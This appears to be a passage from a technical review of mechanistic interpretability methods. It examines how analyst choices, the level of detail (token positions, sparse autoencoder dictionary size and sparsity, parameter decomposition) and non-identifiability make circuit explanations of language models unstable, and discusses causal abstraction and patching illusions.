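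### A rule for filing claims

Mahale proposes a test for whether a claim based on a circuit is stable enough to file under the AI Act:

1. List the choices and the options that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It must always give the same output for the same circuit, and it can't be a language model.
3. Run the specifications and find π*, the share that lead to the commonest statement.
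4. Treat the claim as fit to file only if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of disagreement.

The filer must also report the flip rate, how many specifications each option lost, and a breakdown of any pooled figure. With α at 0.1, 90% of specifications would have to agree. The GPT-2 result has a π* of 41.1%, so it would pass only if α were about 0.59 or higher.

The rule would spare a regulator from having to decide which setting is correct. But the filer chooses the grid, and different grids can lead to different conclusions. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a dispute in which two teams ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers' well-being. One team concluded that any link with digital technology is small, while the other found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. A filer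 could also raise π* by adding many near-copies of specifications that support the preferred statement. Simonsohn and colleagues' ban on redundant specifications would help, but someone would have to enforce it.

A claim can also pass because it is barely informative. Every circuit of 10,000 edges in Mahale's grid led to the same statement, so a filer who fixed the size at 10,000 would get a π* of 100%. Random circuits of that size also all agree with one another. The rule would be much stronger if it also required the discovered circuits to be more stable than random ones of the same size.

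### Are the specifications equally defensible?

A high flip rate shows that the analyst's choices matter, but it is a problem only if those choices are arbitrary. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) distinguish three situations: there is good reason to think the options are equivalent, there is good reason to think some are better, or too little is known to tell. They recommend a full multiverse analysis only for equivalent options, and would treat the analysis as exploratory when equivalence is uncertain.

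Including inferior options can badly distort an estimate of how much the result depends on the analyst's settings. Five choices with two options each give 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better for every choice, only one combination, about 3% of the total, is fully justified. The other 31 can still produce a lot of disagreement in the results.

Mahale's grid probably contains choices of all three kinds. Seeds are clearly equivalent options, since nobody has a reason to prefer one to another. Types of ablation are not equivalent, because Miller and colleagues argued that they can test different claims about a circuit. Rohrer and colleagues cite a case from political science in which much of the variation in a multiverse disappeared once a critic settled on one precise question and dropped the models that didn't address it.

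Discovery methods can also differ in quality. In the larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. It would be a mistake to treat the two methods as equally good on that task. Mahale requires every option to come from a published implementation, but that doesn't guarantee that the option suits the task. One of the seven discovery objectives didn't run on IOI, the software library's own standard example.

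The discards were uneven and left some metrics with many more specifications than others, which makes the grid harder to interpret. The grid also leaves out options that the library doesn't offer, such as optimal ablation. If most of the missing specifications supported the most common statement, including them would lower the flip rate, so Mahale's conclusion that 73.2% is a lower bound for the field as a whole doesn't follow.

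The 41.1% depends on which specifications someone put in the grid, and many of these are closely related, so it should not be read as the probability that the early-layer statement is true. Rohrer and colleagues warn against this "illusion of probability". A safer reading is that each result is possible, provided the specification behind it is sound. Rohrer and colleagues see multiverse analysis as useful for criticising a finding but poor for deciding what is true. Mahale's study is convincing as criticism because it shows that an analyst could get either of two quite different statements from published settings, and that nobody could tell this from a single filing.

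The flip rate doesn't predict how often two analysts would disagree either, because analysts don't pick settings at random. One could measure that disagreement directly. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. A similar project on circuits would show which settings competent people choose.

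It is also unclear how far the numbers apply beyond GPT-2 small and IOI. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, with the same options but three seeds instead of five. The criteria for success or failure are public. When the study appeared, Mahale had not yet run the replication or a test designed for a second task.

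## How does the chosen level of detail change the parts?

Granularity, or level of detail, is harder to vary than a metric or a seed because the results are harder to compare. Two circuits made of edges can easily be compared edge by edge, but there is no such simple way to compare a list of 26 heads with a list of 1,000 edges, or a dictionary of 768 latents with one of 98,304.

The analyst has to make several choices about the level of detail before searching for a circuit. The parts of a circuit can be whole heads or the edges between them. Keeping a head usually means keeping all its outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can make a circuit look far more accurate than keeping only the selected edges. An edge can count as one part for the whole prompt or as a separate part at each token position. The circuit can describe a single prompt or a task, averaged over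 hundreds of prompts. With an SAE, the analyst chooses how many latents the dictionary has and how many can be active at once.

### Merging token positions

Most automated methods give each edge one score for the whole prompt by adding up its scores at every position. Haklay and colleagues, in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two ways in which the total can mislead. These invented scores show both:

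| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −95 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Edge A has the largest effect at any single position but ranks last, because its positive and negative scores cancel. Edge B outranks edge C because it has a small effect at many positions.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much each problem matters by ranking GPT-2 small's edges for the indirect object identification (IOI) task with and without it. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, and favouring small, widespread effects changed 17.5%. When they changed only the sample of prompts, the top edges differed by just 4%, so sampling noise can't explain the changes.

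PEAP is a version of EAP that scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores edges that cross positions, since attention heads carry information from one token to another. On the greater-than task, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from the finer level of detail, because an ordinary circuit that includes an edge has to include it at every position.

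Separate positions create a new problem when prompts differ in length. If one prompt is about a "war" and another about the "Black Plague", every later token is in a different position. PEAP solves this with a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. Someone has to decide where the spans begin and end. For the greater-than task, the human-designed schema separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two. A language model asked to write a schema put all four digits in one span, which made the small circuits less faithful and the larger ones more so. When the model was also told which tokens most influenced GPT-2's answer, it split the year as the human had. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for schemas, so the analyst now has to choose spans instead of edges.

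### One circuit per prompt

A circuit for a whole task can also merge different ways of doing it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, doesn't use patching or corrupted prompts. It starts from the fact that a head attends from one token to another when the vectors at the two tokens match along certain directions, which depend on the head's weights. It then works as follows:

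1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends.
2. Split the vectors at those tokens into what each earlier component contributed along each direction.
3. Remove the most influential contributions one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold.
4. Record the removed contributions, called signals, as edges, and repeat the process for the heads that produced them.

Franco and colleagues applied this to IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and two name orders, and grouped the resulting circuits by overlap. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits instead formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. Which prompts should share a circuit therefore depends on the model, so an analyst can't tell from the prompts alone.

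Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name mover heads, receives different signals in GPT-2's two clusters. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name of the pair. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair and another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", so the name mover attends to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, that cue would pick out the wrong person, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A circuit diagram made of heads would show the same name mover in both cases but not the difference in its input.

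The multilingual model mGPT uses many of the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those components are specific to one language.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters, because a language model wrote the descriptions and only 63% of those for GPT-2 fitted better than chance in a statistical test. The clusters alone don't prove there are two mechanisms, since circuits can look different and still do the same thing. The name mover gives stronger evidence, because its incoming signals point in partly opposite directions in the two clusters.

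### Feature splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They don't see this as much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and the context can determine whether one latent or two is more useful.

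Chanin and colleagues also found a more serious problem, which they named absorption. In another SAE for the same model, one latent seems to detect words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell that word. They trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the activations that indicates an initial S, then looked for other latents that contain some of that direction. The SAE's latent for the word "short" contains about a fifth as much of it as the main S latent, but is about five times as active on that word, so it supplies a similar amount in total. Ablating the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter much more than ablating any other latent. When they first removed the S direction from the "short" latent, ablating it made no significant difference.

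SAE training encourages this arrangement by favouring few active latents. "Short" always starts with S, so describing it accurately takes two active latents, one for the word and one for the letter. If the "short" latent includes the S direction, the S latent can stay off and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which a general feature was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. For this pair, an accurate dictionary uses an average of 0.30 active latents, while an absorbing one uses 0.25. The SAE learned the absorbing dictionary, but it recovered all the features correctly when they occurred independently.

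Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. It also isn't limited to spelling. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes how an SAE may learn one latent for pigs and another for mammals except pigs. *SAEBench* also extends the original test to detect partial absorption. Researchers still use the first-letter test on new designs, including the one in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

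Retraining the SAE with another seed might not reveal the problem, because the training objective rewards absorbing general features into specific ones in every run.

### Swapping latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that larger dictionaries do more than split broad latents into narrower ones, so the choice of size affects more than resolution. The paper defines canonical units as a set of parts that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. It compares eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

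Stitching tests completeness by adding one latent at a time from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the SAE with 768. If the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction should improve. If the smaller SAE already represents that information, the stitched SAE counts it twice and the reconstruction gets worse. Latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and 657 of the 1,536 were below a threshold of this kind. One of these latents was active on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger SAE.

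Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents from a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents could have one for each combination and would need only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no separate latents for "blue" and "square".

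A second SAE, called a meta-SAE, was trained to break a large SAE's latents into smaller components. Its training data were the large SAE's 49,152 decoder vectors, and it learned to rebuild each one from about four of 2,304 components. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The components also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE.

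Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical units, because small dictionaries omit some features and large ones fuse features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives stronger evidence that small SAEs are incomplete than that large SAEs' latents are composites. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, and the unexplained part of the Einstein latent might be what distinguishes him from other famous German scientists. Even if a direction can be written as a sum, GPT-2 may not use the terms separately. The experiments covered only two language models and no very large SAEs.

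### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting the wrong number of active latents produces incorrect latents. Researchers often treat this number as a matter of taste, since fewer active latents give a simpler description and more give a better reconstruction.

One experiment used synthetic data containing five features, two of which were present on average. Four of the features tended to occur together with the fifth. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. A second SAE started from this correct dictionary but was allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from the correct solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the fifth feature's direction. When the features tended not to occur together, these latents took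 on a negative amount of that direction instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly contain a small negative amount of the direction for Harry Potter.

The mixture helps because an SAE that can't activate enough latents can use these correlations to estimate the missing features. In a larger test with 50 features and 11 present on average, an SAE limited to five active latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Anyone comparing the two by reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual standard, would reject the correct one. Allowing 18 active latents also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

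Real language models don't come with a known number of features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to detect when an SAE uses the wrong number of active latents. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so the average similarity between decoder vectors should rise when the number is wrong. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and SAEs near 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The similarity is better for ruling out numbers that are too low than for finding the best one, because it sometimes barely changes over a wide range. In one layer of Gemma, 750 seemed to be too many for some latents and too few for others.

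The best number of active latents may also depend on the task. In earlier work on absorption, Chanin and colleagues found that the cleanest first-letter latents in the first half of Gemma-2-2B came from SAEs with about 25 to 50 active latents, though they warned against treating this range as optimal.

If many SAEs do have too few active latents, choosing settings by their stability across seeds could lead analysts to keep choosing too few. Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs for GPT-2 were more stable with 32 active latents than with 64. GPT-2 small is a much smaller model than Gemma, so 32 may be enough for it, but if it isn't, the more stable dictionary could be the less accurate one.

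### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition could make the choice of dictionary size less important. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which applies to a whole network, unlike the targeted method tPD. Like tPD, it splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces (each with one input direction and one output direction) and a remainder Δ. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so VPD can separate mechanisms that share neurons.

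Training adjusts the pieces together with a second network, which estimates how much each piece matters on each token. This estimate, the causal importance g, runs from 0 (the model's output shouldn't change if the piece is removed) to 1 (the piece is needed). The training objective has several parts:

- Few pieces: a penalty on the sum of gᵖ over all pieces, where p is a positive number, keeps most importances near zero.
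- Ablation: training multiplies every piece by a number m between g and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. It draws some sets of m at random and searches for others that do the most damage.
- Simplicity: a further penalty falls more heavily on pieces that matter on many tokens, to break up pieces that combine unrelated jobs.
- Small remainder: another penalty keeps Δ small. Its importance is fixed at zero, so the model should work without it.

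A piece with g = 1 stays fully on. A piece with g = 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between, and the output should be the same in every combination.

This is a much stricter demand than switching off all the unimportant pieces together, and it is the reason VPD should avoid splitting. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1 that it uses for both cats and dogs. A bad decomposition could split it into a "cat" piece of 1 and a "dog" piece of 1, with a remainder of −1 so that the total is still correct. On a cat, only the cat piece is marked as important. The right output is 1:

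| What is switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| Cat piece only | 1 |
| Cat piece and dog piece | 2 |
| Cat piece and remainder | 0 |
| All three | 1 |

The split passes a test that switches off everything unimportant, because that test covers only the first row. The search for damaging combinations finds the second and third rows, so the split fails. Dividing the weight into two halves of 0.5 doesn't help, because cats and dogs would then each need both halves, which carries a larger penalty than a single piece.

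### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They gave VPD 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 weight matrices. VPD used about 10,000, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

The test for splitting was to repeat the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. By a slightly different count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in every run, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. The same test was run on transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them.

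This is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep splitting parts just because it has room for more. But it doesn't show that the runs found the same parts. The seed comparison that Vigouroux and Sharkey cite found average similarities of about 0.5, which suggests only partial agreement.

VPD also seemed to beat transcoders at reconstruction. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, VPD did less damage to the model's predictions for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting the parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders train on each layer's output. When both had the same training objective, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, though it did better when the two methods were tested on a different objective from the one used in training. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as the latents of standard transcoders if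 importances below 0.1 were ignored.

The pieces in the attention layers suggest that whole heads are often the wrong unit. In one layer, two pieces, each spread over several heads, together make the model attend to recent tokens. When the team ablated query pieces in that layer, attention to recent tokens dropped greatly only for the query piece in this pair. A circuit made of heads would divide this behaviour among several parts.

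### Limits of the decomposition

The pieces don't fully reproduce the model. The original model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is 2.71. The error is 2.72 with all the pieces on and only Δ missing, but 3.02 with only the pieces whose importance is above 0.5. The original model had reached 3.02 after 8% of its training.

The protection against splitting also depends on how thoroughly one searches for damaging combinations of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues switched supposedly unimportant pieces on and off and measured the change in the output using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. Longer searches found combinations that severely damaged the model's predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320.

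They reply that complete robustness isn't desirable. Unused pieces always have tiny effects, and a determined search can combine enough of them to change the output, even if the decomposition is sensible. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations people are likely to perform. This is reasonable for practical work, but it means the analyst's purposes help determine which decompositions pass.

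VPD also involves a choice of granularity. The simplicity penalty influences how finely it divides the weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of how simple a piece is. They sometimes found the opposite of splitting, where one piece took part in two unrelated computations. Some mechanisms need several rank-one pieces, and the step that groups pieces into larger components has its own setting for the number of groups, which they didn't tune carefully.

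### Is any level privileged?

Synthetic data has one correct level of detail because a researcher chose the features. If the researcher put in 50, an SAE either recovers those 50 or doesn't. It is much less clear that a language model contains a definite list of parts. Even Bushnaq and colleagues, who hope to find a network's true mechanisms, note that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

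The right level of detail can depend on the question, but some levels can still be better than others. "This head copies the name" is true of GPT-2 for both orders of the names, and the finer account adds how the head finds the name. The latents for "l" and "L" together amount to a latent for the letter. In these cases the coarse description follows from the fine one, and the analyst can use whichever is convenient. Knowing which heads to ablate may be enough to stop the model copying names, but predicting whether an edit will still work when the names change places requires knowing the signals the head uses to find the name.

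With absorption, by contrast, the finer analysis contradicts the coarse one. If a latent doesn't fire on "short", the description "starts with S" is false for that word, not just simplified. A total that ranks the strongest edge last likewise contradicts the scores at each position rather than simplifying them. In both cases, the coarse analysis is wrong whatever question the analyst is asking.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version of VPD could offer a range of levels of detail within one decomposition. It would estimate how much accuracy is lost by leaving out each part, instead of marking each part as important or unimportant. An analyst could then start with a short description of only the most important parts and add more until the description reproduced the model completely. The analyst would still choose the level of detail, but that choice would no longer change the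 parts.

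## Can one network have several correct explanations?

More data and better settings can make a decomposition more stable, but they don't help if several incompatible explanations pass every test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for each parameter. In the model y = (a + b)x, for example, the data can determine a + b but not a or b separately. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. Under its definition, explanations are identifiable if only one can meet a fixed set of criteria.

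They count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if the explanations propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This applies only if both explanations simplify the network in the same way, so a coarse description doesn't conflict with a finer one.

Researchers use two broad strategies to find explanations. They can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. They can also propose an algorithm and then search the network for places that might hold its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tested whether either strategy leads to a single answer, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

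### Two readings of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 got every answer right.

They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR. A reading gives every neuron a gate and a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. A reading is valid if the gates give the right values on all the test inputs. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

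For one circuit in another network of the same size, they list all 24 valid readings. Here are two of them, with neurons A and B in the first hidden layer and C and D in the second:

| Neuron | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least one input is 0 | Both inputs are 0 |
| B | Both inputs are 0 | At least one input is 0 |
| C | The inputs are equal | The inputs are equal |
| D | At least one input is 0 | The inputs differ |
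| Output | The opposite of C (ignores D) | A copy of D (ignores C) |

Neuron A can have two meanings because its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when only one is, and lowest when neither is. A cut-off of −0.003 groups the first two cases, and a cut-off of 0.321 separates them.

Some of the 24 readings differ from each other less than these two do. The 24 readings use only six different sets of cut-offs, and readings with the same cut-offs assign the same value to every neuron on every input. They differ only in how a gate would respond to combinations of values that never occur in a normal run. An analyst could create such combinations by changing a neuron directly. Changing D should affect the output if reading 2 is right, but not if reading 1 is.

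### Interchange interventions

The algorithm-first strategy does test explanations by changing neurons. An interchange intervention is activation patching carried out on the network and the proposed algorithm in parallel. Suppose the algorithm computes XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are:

1. Run the algorithm on (0, 0). "At least one" is 0 and "not both" is 1, so the answer is 0.
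2. Run it on (1, 1), where "at least one" is 1.
3. Copy that value into the first run. Both conditions now hold, so the answer becomes 1, although XOR is 0 for both pairs of inputs.
4. Do the same in the network, by copying the activation of the neuron that supposedly holds "at least one". If the explanation is right, the network's output should also become 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the first XOR network and found 159 ways to place the algorithms' intermediate values that scored 100%, including some for each algorithm.

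In the second network they tried 56 logical formulas for XOR. Four fitted perfectly, with 12 placements in total. The count of four slightly exaggerates the disagreement, because two of the formulas are nearly the same, since one uses "both inputs are 1" where the other uses "not both". But the location is still uncertain. For the algorithm in the example above, either of two neurons could hold "at least one input is 1" with a perfect score.

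### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had just one circuit reading. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits. Choosing the sparsest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

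Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer that learned between one and six logic gates, the number fell significantly up to four gates and didn't change significantly after that. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. But language models are vastly larger, and Chen and colleagues' two barely overlapping IOI circuits show that they can also have more than one explanation.

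Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least that many. A larger network therefore doesn't automatically remove the problem, though this task is very easy and the part they searched is still tiny.

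### Causal abstraction

Interchange interventions come from a theory called causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a small hand-built network. The network receives two pairs of numbers and computes whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the numbers match in both pairs or in neither. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers in the first pair. Both neurons are 0 if the numbers match, and one is positive if they don't. Together, the two neurons therefore correspond to a variable in the algorithm, "the first pair match".

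An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a translation like this remains accurate under interventions. This means that changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the state first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a map, φ, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. It replaces some of those coordinates with their values from another run, converts the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts φ so that the network's answers match the algorithm's. In most work φ is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

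### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible answer.
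- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if one ignores rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition. The third can fail in principle, but they cite evidence that it usually holds for language models.

The proof builds φ one layer at a time:

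1. Give each set of activations that can occur a code made of several numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the whole set. This is possible because the activations that occur can be put in a numbered list, while there are far too many real numbers to list.
2. Assign one number in the code to each of the algorithm's variables in that layer. Since the number identifies the activations, one can look up the variable's value from it.
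3. An interchange intervention copies one of these numbers from another run. This can produce a mixed code that never occurs normally, but the mixed code still contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer.
4. Let φ convert each mixed code into unused activations that make the network give that answer. The third condition guarantees that suitable activations exist.

In the XOR example, the mixed code would combine "at least one" from (1, 1) with everything else from (0, 0). The algorithm outputs 1 for this code, so φ would return activations that make the network output 1. In effect, φ is a lookup table that performs the algorithm's computation, so a perfect score no longer shows that the network performs it.

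### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find one. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as φ. They tried to align Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to an algorithm that records the order of the names in an IOI prompt and uses it to choose the answer. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they break its last condition.

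The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer φ, the alignment was nearly perfect at every step tested, before and after that point. On the task of comparing two pairs, the most complex maps reached over 80% on small untrained networks.

The maps were less successful in two other tests. When the training and test prompts used different names, accuracy on the test prompts was low, which suggests that φ had memorised details of the training names. For an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the reversible network was too small to learn the required map.

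Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Analysts who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, every algorithm fits. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how complex a map should be.

### The case for linear maps

The simplest reply is to keep φ linear. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. Geiger and colleagues add that later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly. They know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although some small recurrent networks do store variables this way.

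Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps too, but say they can't formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also partly learn the task. Restricting the maps to linear ones wouldn't make explanations unique either, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 placements by assigning variables directly to neurons, without changing coordinates.

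### Dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that patching even a single linear direction can create a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network takes an input x and has three hidden neurons, with values x, 0 and x. It multiplies these values by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is x. The third neuron carries the signal, the first has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if activated.

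Suppose the input is 1, and the analyst patches from a run with input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the first two neurons equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch only uses variation in the first neuron to activate the second, but the result makes it look as though this direction carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names in IOI prompts. In an MLP block that contributes little to the task, patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire block increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream,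 the same test shrank the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they regard that direction as genuine.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good directions. They applied it to the toy network's third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues think really carries the signal. When they removed the part of its direction that can't affect the output, only 20% of the effect remained, so the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

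That figure depends on not rescaling what remains of the direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the original. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues say instead that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because only one direction in the toy network affects the output and both tests reduce to patching along it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

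Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, and they see this as a failed search rather than a discovery. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift in preference is a fairer measure, because several components usually contribute to the same task and one alone may not be able to change the answer.

The dispute is partly about what counts as the network's own mechanism. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and describe these effects as facts about the geometry of the network's representations. They say the toy network has two valid explanations, much as x − x + x contains two copies of x. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy example are artificial, because rotating the coordinates would give the misleading direction the third neuron's role. They think the GPT-2 case is different because a rotation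 there would have to mix activations from separate components.

In the toy network, patching the third neuron raises the output by 4, and so does patching (1, 1, 0). Patching the remaining perpendicular direction, (1, −1, 0), lowers it by 4. The three effects add up to 4, which is the effect of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that effects add up in this way approximately in general. Patching part of a state can therefore have a larger effect than patching all of it only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

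DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In a small model judging film reviews, a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect alongside any learned one. By that comparison, the MLP direction in GPT-2 looks suspicious, but an excess isn't enough to reject a direction, because the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%).

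### Is a unique explanation necessary?

If uniqueness matters, one option is to require an explanation to account for every internal state and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out, as Méloux and colleagues suggest. In the second XOR network, an analyst who placed "at least one input is 1" in one neuron would then have to explain what the other suitable neuron does. The requirement would probably also block the current form of the proof by Sutter and colleagues, which uses the spare neurons to carry information forward. Méloux and colleagues didn't test how many explanations would meet this requirement, and for a language model the full account could be enormous.

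Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and are even willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that fits under some map, because each map gives the analyst a way to control the network. But they don't think every such claim explains much. For example, a network for the task of comparing two pairs might work out the final answer in one step and separately record whether the first pair match. Those two values determine whether the second pair match, so under a suitable map the network implements the step-by-step algorithm, even though no part of it compares the second pair separately.

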